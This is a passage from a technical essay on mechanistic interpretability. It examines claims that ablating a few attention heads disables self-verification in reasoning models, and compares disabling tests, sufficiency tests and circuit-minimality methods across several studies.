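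Lee and colleagues got a higher rate by also zeroing the "not solved" vectors. This is surprising at first, because removing signals of failure should make the model more likely to accept a solution. Their explanation is that SiLU gives inactive neurons small negative activations, so an inactive "not solved" neuron adds a little of the opposite of its vector. That opposite is often related to success. For example, one vector lies near "inefficient", and its negative lies near "successful". Zeroing the "not solved" vectors would then remove some weak evidence of success. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the activation mᵢ is the product of SiLU(gᵢ · x) and uᵢ · x. When gᵢ · x is negative, mᵢ is negative only if uᵢ · x is positive, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often that is so.

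The heads and the vectors appear to be connected. When Lee and colleagues switched off the three heads, the activations of the top "solved" neurons dropped sharply, in most cases to near zero or below. This fits an account in which the heads read the target number and activate the "solved" neurons, which then promote words like "yes". But zeroing the selected neurons was less effective than removing the heads, so the heads probably also influence the verdict by other routes, perhaps through neurons outside the top 50 in each layer. Part of the gap may also arise because zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution, whereas removing the heads often made the activation negative, which pushes the running state away from success.

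### The base model and a larger model

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the original Qwen2.5-3B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They hadn't trained either model on CountDown. They put five solved puzzles in the prompt so that both models would copy the same format.

| Model | Heads attending to the target | Smaller set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
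| Qwen2.5-3B trained on CountDown | 33 of 576 (5.7%) | 3 (0.5%) | Near perfect for both sets |
| Original Qwen2.5-3B | 33 of 576 (5.7%) | the same 3 | Near perfect for the 33 if partial successes count; lower for the 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 552 of 1,920 (29%) | 351 (18%) | Mostly partial successes; the 351 did better than the 552 |

The 33 heads seem to have a similar function before and after training, but the three heads alone have much less control over the original model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

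Two other pieces of evidence fit the first half of that suggestion. In a second working post, *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025), Lee asked the original model to judge the trained model's attempts with "Yes" or "No", before and after switching off the 29 heads from the earlier post. Lee concluded that the two models use the same mechanism. Lihao Sun, a co-author of the three-head study, later led *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, a broader study with Dong and colleagues of the internal states that models pass through as they reason. It reports that these states already have a step-by-step structure in base models, and that reasoning training mainly speeds up their progress to the states associated with finishing. The study examined how models represent reasoning steps, so it doesn't test whether these heads do the checking.

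The evidence that training concentrated the mechanism is weaker. *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* also finds that the relevant weights barely differ between the two models. The weight vectors' cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction, was 1 in every case, and their lengths usually changed by less than 0.00001. Tiny changes across billions of weights can still add up to different behaviour, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis. But the original model's prompt included five solved puzzles and the trained model's included none, and the extra text might involve other heads. Running the trained model on the five-example prompt would distinguish the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing so.

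To find the 14B model's "solved" and "not solved" vectors, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the two models' token vectors, using 100,000 tokens, and applied it to the directions of the small model's probe. They also lowered the attention threshold for the 14B model from 10% to 5%, reasoning that a longer prompt spreads attention across more tokens.

The threshold made a large difference, and 5% worked best of the three settings Lee and colleagues describe. The low rates of 0.4% full success and 25% partial success came from the 10% setting. They think that many heads just below the threshold also attended to the solution and compensated for the removed heads. At 2.5%, the model's output departed from the expected format much more often, which made the result harder to score.

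The 0.4% figure can't come from 300 cases, because one success in 300 is 0.3% and two are 0.7%. One success in 250 would fit. Either Lee and colleagues tested this model on a different number of puzzles, or they left some puzzles out of the calculation.

Even at the 5% threshold, the 14B model usually recovered. It would mark a correct attempt as "(not 62)" and then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that the larger model has a larger verification circuit. But the same heads may have made the correction after they were switched back on. If the researchers followed the same schedule as before, the heads were off only when the model was about to write a verdict in the standard format, and were on again by the time it wrote "Wait". Keeping the heads off for the rest of the output would show whether other components can recognise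 the solution without them.

The smaller set of 351 heads also had a higher success rate than the full 552. Lee and colleagues infer that some of the heads that attend to the target, or some of their interactions, do not help with verification. Some of the other 201 heads may push the model towards rejecting attempts, so removing them makes acceptance more likely. Removing them may also produce more malformed outputs, which the chart shows separately.

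### What Lee and colleagues claim

Lee and colleagues call the three heads a critical component, not a full circuit, partly because other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets that also disabled verification. They also limit the claim to context-based verification. Many reasoning tasks don't put the answer in the prompt, so a head that attends to the target number would have no such token to attend to. They speculate that prior-based verification uses similar internal signals of success and failure, but they didn't test this.

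Given these limits, other models and tasks may involve different mechanisms. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a study of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, also identifies self-verification as an important influence on whether the reasoning succeeds. This suggests that self-verification matters beyond CountDown, but it doesn't establish that a few heads control it in the gpt-oss models, and the 14B result is a reason to doubt that they do.

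## What does perfect success after removing a given number of heads mean?

Lee and colleagues ranked their candidate heads and switched off one more at a time until the success rate was perfect, which took three heads. In an appendix they try seven different rankings, and the number of heads needed ranges from three to 17.

### Seven rankings

Four of the rankings score heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "solved" neurons, averaged over different numbers of neurons (N). The other three rank heads by how much they attend to the target number, by how similar their weights are to the average input weights of the "solved" neurons, and by how similar their weights are to the probe's direction. A "perfect" rate in this comparison includes partial successes. In the table, "the trio" means L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10, the three heads from the main result.

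| Ranking | Heads removed | Where the list completes the trio | Last head listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, N = 50 | 15 | 15th head | L17H14 |
| Score, N = 100 | 6 | 6th head | L17H11 |
| Score, N = 200 | 3 | 3rd head | L17H10 |
| Score, N = 300 | 12 | 12th head | L17H10 |
| Attention to the target | 8 | Never (no L17H11) | L22H14 |
| Similarity to input weights | 17 | Never (no L17H10) | L19H8 |
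| Similarity to the probe | 17 | 9th head | L13H6 |

Two of the published numbers look like mistakes. For N = 100, Lee and colleagues give the number of heads as 100, but they list only six, and there were only 33 candidates. They probably repeated the value of N. The appendix also mentions 25 candidate heads, where the main text has 33. The lists together name 29 different heads, so 25 can't be right for them.

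Different rankings are expected to give different sets of heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats it as known that circuits made of components such as heads are not unique, and notes that the result depends on which variables researchers intervene on and how they measure faithfulness. But L17H14 is in all seven lists, L17H11 and L17H10 are in six each, and all three are in five, so the lists don't amount to seven separate mechanisms.

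### Passengers

Lee and colleagues don't say whether they list the heads in order of removal. If they do, three of the longer lists end with the head that completes the trio. With N = 50, for example, switching off 14 heads, including L17H11 and L17H10, did not produce a perfect score, but also switching off L17H14 did. Removing the other 12 heads may have made no difference to the result.

The lists provide some evidence that they are in order. Four of the longer ones contain the whole trio. If their order were random, three or more of the four would end with one of the trio only about 6% of the time. Each member of the trio completes one of the lists: L17H14 for N = 50, L17H11 for N = 100 and L17H10 for N = 300. So each seems to make a difference in at least one setting, which would be hard to explain if only one head mattered.

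The ranking can also change substantially with N. Lee and colleagues report that their results for the 14B model stop changing once N reaches 200. But in the small model, increasing N from 200 to 300 moves L17H10 from third to twelfth, and the number of heads removed rises from 3 to 12.

Two lists reach a perfect score without the full trio, so there must be at least one other way to disable verification. These two lists share four heads: L17H14, L13H6, L19H8 and L22H14. Each list ends with the head that completes this group, so removing these four may be enough to disable verification, and the other heads on the lists may be unnecessary. This is only a guess from the published lists, but switching off just those four heads would test it.

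### Disabling sets and sufficient sets

Reliability engineers similarly ask which combinations of parts must fail for a machine to fail. They call a set of parts a cut set if the machine fails when all of them fail, and a path set if the machine keeps working when every part outside it fails. For attention heads, a cut set corresponds to a disabling set and a path set to a sufficient set. A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller subset of it meets the same definition.

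Suppose that a model can recognise a correct solution only if head h1 works and at least one of h2 and h3 works too. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)*, a course text on reliability, gives a formula for a system with this structure:

φ(x) = x₁(1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃))

Each xᵢ is 1 if component i works and 0 if it doesn't, and φ is 1 if the system works. With only h2 off, φ = 1 × (1 − 1 × 0) = 1, so the behaviour survives. With both h2 and h3 off, φ = 1 × (1 − 1 × 1) = 0. The full results are:

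| Heads switched off | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Present |
| Only h2, or only h3 | Present |
| Both h2 and h3 | Absent |
| h1, with or without others | Absent |

The minimal disabling sets are {h1} and {h2, h3}. The minimal sufficient sets are {h1, h2} and {h1, h3}. Each disabling set must share at least one head with each sufficient set, because otherwise switching off the disabling set would leave a sufficient set intact and the behaviour would continue. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a "necessary circuit" as a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. It distinguishes this from the weaker property that a disabling test checks, which is that removing the set breaks the network as it currently runs.

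A bottleneck is a head that the model can't do without, so it forms a disabling set on its own. Other disabling sets don't have to include it. For example, h1 can be a bottleneck while {h2, h3} is also a disabling set. L17H14's presence in all seven lists therefore doesn't show that it is a bottleneck. If L17H14 were in every disabling set, switching off all the other heads wouldn't stop the behaviour, and L17H14 alone would be enough to keep it going. One could begin to test this by switching off the other 32 candidates and leaving L17H14 on. L17H14 also doesn't seem to be a complete bottleneck, because it comes first in three of the lists and, if these are in order, removing it alone didn't give a perfect score.

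These definitions are simplest for a single prompt. With 300 puzzles, a set gets a perfect score only if switching it off stops the behaviour on every one. Suppose switching off h1 is enough on 298 puzzles, but the other two also require switching off a fourth head, h4. Then the smallest set with a perfect score is {h1, h4}, although h4 matters on fewer than 1% of the puzzles.

### Where a greedy search stops

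Lee and colleagues used a greedy search, which goes through the heads in a fixed order and stops at the first success. It doesn't check whether the earlier removals were necessary. In the example with h1, h2 and h3, the order of the heads determines the answer.

- If the order starts with h1, the search stops after one head and finds {h1}.
- If the order starts with h2 and then h1, the first removal has no effect and the second stops the behaviour. The search returns {h2, h1}, which isn't minimal because h2 is a passenger.
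- If the order starts with h2 and then h3, the search returns {h2, h3}. This set is minimal, since both heads are needed, but it isn't the smallest, because {h1} would have been enough.

A researcher could therefore report that disabling the same behaviour requires removing one head or two, depending only on how the heads are ranked. The ranking may also have inflated the 15-head list for N = 50, if 12 of those heads did not need to be removed.

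A passenger head can still contribute to the behaviour. With {h2, h1} removed, restoring h2 changes nothing because h1 is still off. But h2 contributes in the intact model, and the model depends on it whenever h3 is missing. So the 12 possible passengers could still help with verification, even if the score would have been perfect without removing them.

### When removing more heads restores the behaviour

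The examples so far assume that removing more heads can't bring a behaviour back. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* calls a system coherent if every component is relevant and the system never gets worse when a component starts working. Its results about cut sets and path sets hold only for coherent systems, and a language model needn't be coherent, because some heads work against the behaviour.

Suppose a model adds up evidence for accepting its solution and accepts it whenever the total is zero or higher. The rest of the model contributes +1, heads A and B contribute +2 each, and a suppressor head S contributes −3.

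| Heads switched off | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | Accepts |
| A | 0 | Accepts |
| A and B | −2 | Rejects |
| A, B and S | +1 | Accepts |

Removing heads A and B stops the behaviour, but removing S as well restores it. A greedy search finds {A, B} only if it removes both of them before S. In the other four of the six possible orders, it removes all three heads without recording a success. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that these heads don't control the behaviour.

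With the suppressor present, a disabling set also need not overlap with every sufficient set. The rest of the model accepts the solution without any of the three heads, so the empty set is sufficient, and no set of heads can overlap with it. Yet removing {A, B} from the full model still disables the behaviour.

Lee and colleagues found something similar in their 14B model, where switching off 351 heads succeeded more often than switching off the 552 heads they had selected them from. The small model's probe-based list may be another case. If it is in order, the full trio and six other heads were off by the ninth head, but the score still wasn't perfect, and the search continued to the 17th. If the trio alone gives a perfect score on the same puzzles, switching off some of those six must have made the model accept a solution it would otherwise have rejected.

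The other lists narrow down which of the six are responsible. L17H13, L4H5 and L15H8 each appear with the trio in another list that reached a perfect score. The remaining three, L18H7, L21H2 and L22H12, appear only in the probe-based list, so they are the most likely suppressors, although a combination of heads could have the same effect. The list may also be out of order, or the searches may have used different puzzles. Even one accepted solution out of 300 would make the score imperfect.

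The probe-based list also weakens the argument that the trio is minimal, because it seems to contradict the assumption that removing more heads never restores verification. If that assumption held, the other lists would show that no two members of the trio are enough. The first 14 heads for N = 50 include L17H11 and L17H10, the first five for N = 100 include L17H14 and L17H10, and the first 11 for N = 300 include L17H14 and L17H11. None of these larger sets gave a perfect score. Without the assumption, one of these pairs could still give a perfect score alone, and removing the extra heads could have lowered the score.

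### Testing whether a disabling set is minimal

"Minimal" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four levels for circuits that preserve a behaviour. The equivalents for disabling sets are:

| Level | Requirement for a disabling set |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The behaviour returns after restoring one particular head |
| Locally minimal | The behaviour returns after restoring any single head |
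| Subset-minimal | The behaviour returns after restoring any group of heads |
| Cardinally minimal | The model has no smaller disabling set |

A minimal disabling set ordinarily means a subset-minimal one. A greedy search that stops at the first success guarantees only a quasi-minimal set. The score wasn't perfect before the last removal, so the last head must have made a difference, but the earlier ones may not be needed. The set {h2, h1} is quasi-minimal because restoring h1 brings the behaviour back, even though restoring h2 doesn't.

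A simple improvement is to restore the heads one at a time after the search has succeeded. If the score stays perfect with a head restored, the researcher leaves that head on and tries the next one. Starting from {h2, h1}, restoring h2 changes nothing, so h2 stays on. Restoring h1 brings the behaviour back, so h1 must stay off, leaving {h1}. Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of one-by-one removal gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The same reasoning applies to disabling sets if removing more heads never restores the behaviour. Checking all seven of Lee and colleagues' lists would take one run per listed head, or 78 runs.

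Without that assumption, single-head checks can miss unnecessary components. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, in which the network should output x₂. Its three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them by exclusive or, which cancels two copies of the same signal. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which is correct. The three-component circuit is therefore locally minimal, although one component would be enough.

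Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a similar failure in the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used for their 26-head circuit. In their example, one component performs a task perfectly, another always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1. Removing only one of the last two ruins the answer, so both appear necessary, but removing both has no effect. They conclude that researchers should calculate minimality for every subset of a circuit, not only for single components. The test in *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, has the same weakness because it patches the circuit's components one at a time and requires performance to drop by a set amount each time.

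Checking every subset is practical for a small set. The trio has only six smaller non-empty subsets, while a list of 17 heads has 131,070. If the lists are in order, Lee and colleagues have already tested three of the six: L17H14 alone and L17H14 with L17H11 in the search for N = 200, and L17H14 with L17H10 in the attention-based search. None gave a perfect score. L17H11 alone, L17H10 alone and the two together remain untested. If these also fall short of a perfect score, the trio is subset-minimal on those puzzles, whether or not removing more heads can restore the behaviour.

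### The cost of finding the smallest set

Even if the trio passes that test, a different pair of heads could still disable verification. To rule this out, a researcher would have to try every head and every pair. The number of sets to test increases quickly with the number of heads:

| Heads to search | Single heads | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 candidates in the small model | 33 | 528 | 5,456 |
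| All 576 heads in the small model | 576 | 165,600 | 31,684,800 |
| All 1,920 heads in the 14B model | 1,920 | 1,842,240 | 1,177,805,440 |

It would take 561 runs to show whether any one or two of the 33 candidate heads are enough. With 300 puzzles and 100 tokens per puzzle, this means generating about 17 million tokens, which should be manageable for a 3-billion-parameter model. The total could be far lower, because a researcher can reject a set as soon as the model accepts a solution on one puzzle. Searching all 576 heads for pairs would take about 300 times as many runs, and testing every set of three in the larger model would be impractical.

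Adolfi and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. One problem they analyse is very close to the search for a small disabling set: given a network, an input and a maximum size, find a set of neurons within that size whose removal changes the output. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed set is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

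Looking only for small sets doesn't solve the problem either. Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small, because the running time grows explosively only with that quantity. Adolfi and colleagues show that the size of the disabling set is unlikely to be such a quantity. They also rule out several kinds of approximation. For example, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no efficient method can guarantee finding a set that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons. A greedy search might get close, but the researcher generally can't tell from it how close.

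Checking a proposed set is easier. Adolfi and colleagues also study whether a network's output survives the removal of every subset of a given set, up to a certain size. The part of the computation that grows explosively depends on the size of the given set, not the size of the network. It is therefore feasible to check the trio completely, even though finding the smallest disabling set may not be.

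Adolfi and colleagues' proofs concern the worst case for neurons in simple feed-forward networks. They argue that the results matter for transformers, which contain such networks, but they don't prove anything about attention heads. A trained model may also have a structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They suggest that programs that delete one component at a time often produce interesting results because these programs are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can include many unnecessary components.

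Researchers who look for sufficient sets face the same problem. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, estimate that an exact search would have to examine about 2ⁿ subsets of n heads, or more than 10¹⁷³ for 576 heads. They use random sampling to find heads in Gemma-9B that help it classify sentences and sums as correct or incorrect. Their program first removes blocks of five adjacent layers to find the layers that matter most. It then samples groups of heads from those layers, ten groups at a time, and discards the worst group if its performance is below a threshold. They prove that the program is unlikely to miss many groups of unimportant heads, under simplifying assumptions about how importance is distributed, but this doesn't guarantee that the final set is the smallest. To meet the threshold in their experiments, a set had to recover only a quarter of the performance lost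 when the program removed all the candidate heads.

A lower bound on circuit size would show how far a greedy result could be from the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues obtain one for sufficient circuits by collecting small "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the smallest group of components that meets this condition can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. In small image-recognition networks, some circuits from their greedy search matched this bound, so no smaller circuit would work.

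The same method could give a lower bound for disabling sets. If a researcher found three sufficient sets with no heads in common, any disabling set would have to include a head from each, so at least three heads. Both versions assume that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues guarantee this by requiring a circuit to work for every value the other components could take within a chosen range. A circuit that passes will still work when some of those components return to their normal values. However, the certification is slow. For one image-recognition network, a greedy search that certified each removal across a continuous range of inputs took almost 3,000 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for a search that only tested sampled inputs.

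### What the number of heads measures

When a search reaches perfect success after removing k heads, k is an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of heads whose removal disables the behavior, given those prompts, that kind of ablation and that definition of success. If the three-head result is correct, the smallest set that disables verification on those puzzles has one, two or three heads. A perfect score after removing 17 heads is consistent with this, since 17 is also an upper bound, but a looser one.

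The number of heads removed, k, is a poor measure of how many heads take part in the behaviour. Suppose a model needs h1 and any one of 99 other heads. Switching off h1 is enough to stop the behaviour, so k can be as low as 1 even though 100 heads contribute. If any one of 50 heads can produce the behaviour alone, a researcher has to switch off all 50 to stop it, although the model needs only one. k may therefore be small because the behaviour depends on a few essential heads, or large because many heads can substitute for one another.

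This makes it risky to compare models by k. Lee and colleagues removed three heads from their small model and 351 from the 14B model, but this doesn't show that the larger model's mechanism is 117 times as large. Many of the 351 heads could be unnecessary for perfect success, and a different ranking might have reached it after removing far fewer. The larger model could also have more backup heads without using more heads for any one verdict.

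The count also depends on what a researcher treats as one component. In the example from Niels and Iván, treating the +1 and −1 components as a single unit shows immediately that the model doesn't need them. In the small model, the trio's three heads all appear to belong to the same group of eight that share keys and values. A researcher who switched off whole groups might therefore report that removing one group is enough, as long as removing the other five heads as well didn't restore the behaviour.

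The success rate after each removal would be more informative than k alone. Suppose removing one, two and three heads gives success rates of 0%, 0% and 100% in one model, and 90%, 98% and 100% in another. Both searches stop at k = 3. In the first model, the heads seem to back each other up, since the behaviour persists until all three are removed. In the second, the first head accounts for most of the effect, and the other two matter only on a few prompts. Lee and colleagues report the k at which each search stopped but not the earlier success rates, so we can't tell which pattern their three heads follow.

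## Do the heads that stop a behaviour also suffice to produce it?

Heads that stop a behaviour when disabled often can't produce it on their own. Lee and colleagues' three heads passed a disabling test, but they may still depend on many other heads to produce a verdict. Researchers need a keep-only test to find out whether a set of heads is enough, because a set can score perfectly on one test and fail the other completely.

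Suppose again that a behaviour requires head h1 and at least one of heads h2 and h3. Turning off h1 always stops the behaviour, so h1's disabling rate is 100%. But h1 can't produce the behaviour alone, so its keep-only rate is 0%. Heads h1 and h2 together always produce it, so their keep-only rate is 100%. Turning off h2 alone never stops the behaviour, because h3 does the same job, so h2's disabling rate is 0%.

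The disabling result is evidence that h1 is necessary for the behaviour, and the keep-only result is evidence that h1 and h2 together are sufficient. Both claims apply only under the test conditions. On other prompts, the model might produce the behaviour without h1, or h1 and h2 might not be enough to produce it.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Later keep-only studies borrow much of their method from Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". One way to solve it is to discard the repeated name and output the other one. According to Wang and colleagues, the 26 heads in their circuit do this in three steps.

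1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads and four induction heads signal that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on two previous token heads, which copy "John" to the token after its first occurrence.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the last position, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

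The other ten heads are two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which copy the name when the usual name movers are turned off.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles individually. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the running state at a name through each head's V and O matrices and converted the result into token scores. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also patched the S-inhibition heads with misleading signals about the repeated name's position, identity or both. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the identity was wrong, to −0.99 when only the position was wrong, and to −3.16 when both were wrong. With both wrong, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

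### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C is replaced by its average output. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

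The circuit's average margin, F(C), was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. An appendix table seems to contradict this, because it implies that F(C) is 2.62, or 74% of the model's margin. Both percentages compare average margins, so neither is a success rate, which would be the share of sentences the circuit gets right.

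Faithfulness turned out to be too weak a test. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without those backups could still be faithful, since the name movers perform the task when they are on, but it would poorly predict what the model does when they are off.

They illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. The second criterion, completeness, therefore compares the circuit with the model after the same heads have been removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, this score should be small:

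incompleteness = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

C ∖ K is the circuit C with the heads in K also turned off. If C is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit has no heads left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds. The score is therefore large, which shows that C₁ isn't the whole mechanism.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave low scores. A greedy search for bad cases found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (A high percentage is bad here, unlike the 87% for faithfulness.) One of these subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Wang and colleagues could not explain what was missing, because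 the subsets mixed heads from several classes.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. For each v, there should be a set K of other heads for which this score is high:

minimality score = |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

A backup head may do nothing until the name movers are off, so K, the set of heads turned off beforehand, can include the name movers. Scores ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference, for two backup heads, to about 37%, for a duplicate token head. The score also counts changes that improve performance. For example, with one negative name mover already off, removing the other raised the circuit's logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

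A circuit that is minimal in this sense isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient set. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup heads, no negative name movers and only two induction heads, and reported a faithfulness score of 0.1. Whether that is the raw gap or a fraction of 3.56, the simpler circuit matches the full model at least as closely as the 26-head one does, so it would be the better choice if only sufficiency mattered. The larger circuit better predicts what happens when heads are removed at random or by class, although the greedy search found similarly large failures in both.

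### A circuit for logic puzzles

*A Implies B* applies a keep-only test to much larger models. A typical puzzle states that A or B implies C, that D implies E, that A and D are true, and that B is false. The shortest correct proof starts with "A" if the question is about C and with "D" if it is about E. The study examines only this first word, because the model has to find the right rule and fact before writing it.

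To find the heads, the researchers asked about C but replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the question about E, and looked for a shift from "A" towards "D". To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all the heads outside it at once, so that only the proposed heads could respond to the question about C.

The circuit in Gemma-2-9B has 13 heads. Four locate the relevant rule, three move that information to the last position, four look up the facts and two select the first word. The table shows the logit difference as a fraction of the intact model's, for this circuit and a similar one in Mistral-7B.

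| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The circuit without the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| The circuit without the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| The circuit without the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| The circuit without the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A score of −1 means the model favours the wrong first word as strongly as it normally favours the right one. The 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B are enough to reverse the normal preference almost completely.

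The last four rows report tests that disable heads in the reduced model. They show that the circuit needs each family of heads when all heads outside the circuit are frozen. The intact model may not need every family, because its other heads are free to react and might compensate.

The test also removes less than it seems to. The two prompts are identical until the word that names the variable in the question, and heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. Before that word, every head has the same output in both runs, so freezing it changes nothing. The circuit can still use anything the model computed from the rules and facts. *A Implies B* acknowledges this limit by defining the circuit as the heads that are sensitive to the question, and it warns that replacing the output of lower layers with zeros or averages could break the circuit completely. The result therefore shows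 that 13 heads are enough to pass on a change in the question, which is a narrower claim than that they can solve the puzzle.

How the researchers chose heads also affected the scores. In Mistral-7B, four heads share each set of keys and values. Patching heads individually missed two heads, which the researchers added after patching whole groups. They also let one rule-locating head act at an extra position, partly because this tended to improve the score. These choices are reasonable when looking for a circuit, but they can make the final score of 0.98 somewhat optimistic unless the researchers confirm it on new puzzles.

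### Heads that restore a score when added back

Chowdhary and colleagues use "sufficient" in a weaker sense. They look for the smallest set of heads, H, such that any K of its members bring the score above a threshold when added back to the rest of the model. The threshold is:

S(B) + ε × (S(M) − S(B))

S(M) is the full model's score, and S(B) is its score with all the candidate heads turned off. In the experiments on Gemma-9B, K is 10 and ε is 0.25. When the model judges whether sums are correct, S(M) is 0.99 and S(B) is 0.55, so the threshold is 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66, while guessing would score 0.5. For the grammar task, the threshold is only 0.59.

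These scores come from a simple classifier, not from the model's answers. Chowdhary and colleagues compress the model's final state to at most five numbers and train the classifier to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. A set of heads can therefore pass if the final state contains the right information, even if the model would give the wrong answer.

Chowdhary and colleagues' formal definition is also too easy to satisfy as written. If H contains exactly ten heads, the only way to add back ten of them is to restore the whole model, which always meets the threshold, so any ten heads would qualify. They list a further property that rules this out: the model should perform poorly without H. Their idea of sufficiency therefore depends partly on what happens when the heads are disabled.

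Even with that condition, the test doesn't show that ten heads can do the task alone, because the candidates come from about a quarter of the layers and the heads in the other layers stay on throughout. The search also found somewhat different heads in different trials, which Chowdhary and colleagues take as a sign that each task may have several equivalent circuits.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

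Other methods build the keep-only test into the search itself. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, express the goal as finding the smallest part G′ of a model G that performs almost as well as the whole:

minimise |G′| subject to L(G′) ≤ L(G) + ε

L is the loss, which measures error on the task, and ε is the extra error the researcher will tolerate. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs. Haider and colleagues prune the components themselves, from whole layers of heads down to individual neurons.

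Their method runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19" and the same sentence with 1901. Each component has a mask m between 0 and 1, and its output is a mixture of the two runs:

output = m × normal output + (1 − m) × corrupted output

Training adjusts all the masks together. It rewards correct answers and similarity to the full model, and penalises every component that stays on. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the components with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

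Haider and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small. The table gives their results on the name task, with the percentage of components pruned converted to the number of components kept. DiscoGP prunes individual weights as well as connections. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's output.

| Method | Heads kept (of 144) | MLPs kept (of 12) | Accuracy | Divergence |
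|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| DiscoGP | 59 | 12 | 93.1% | 6.687 |
| Haider and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 95.8% | 0.466 |

Head counts somewhat understate how much Edge Pruning removes, because it may cut most of a head's connections and still keep the head. DiscoGP's circuit usually gave the right answer, but its output was very different from the full model's, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that a circuit matches the model. On another task, choosing a year later than the one in the prompt, the method of Haider and colleagues kept only nine heads and six MLPs and reached 99.2% accuracy.

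Training the masks in this search may create a new solution, because some combination of components might perform the task even if the intact model never uses them together. Haider and colleagues think this is more likely when a method replaces the pruned outputs with zeros or averages. They use corrupted prompts instead because these push the model towards a wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain components that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This makes the test harder, but the search can still select any combination that passes. Disabling the selected components in the intact model would help, because removing components that the model doesn't normally use should have little effect.

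### Small circuits in models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI ran both kinds of test on the same circuits. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron would have few enough connections for a person to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

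They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. If the loss were the same on every prompt, the right token would have a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall language-modelling loss.

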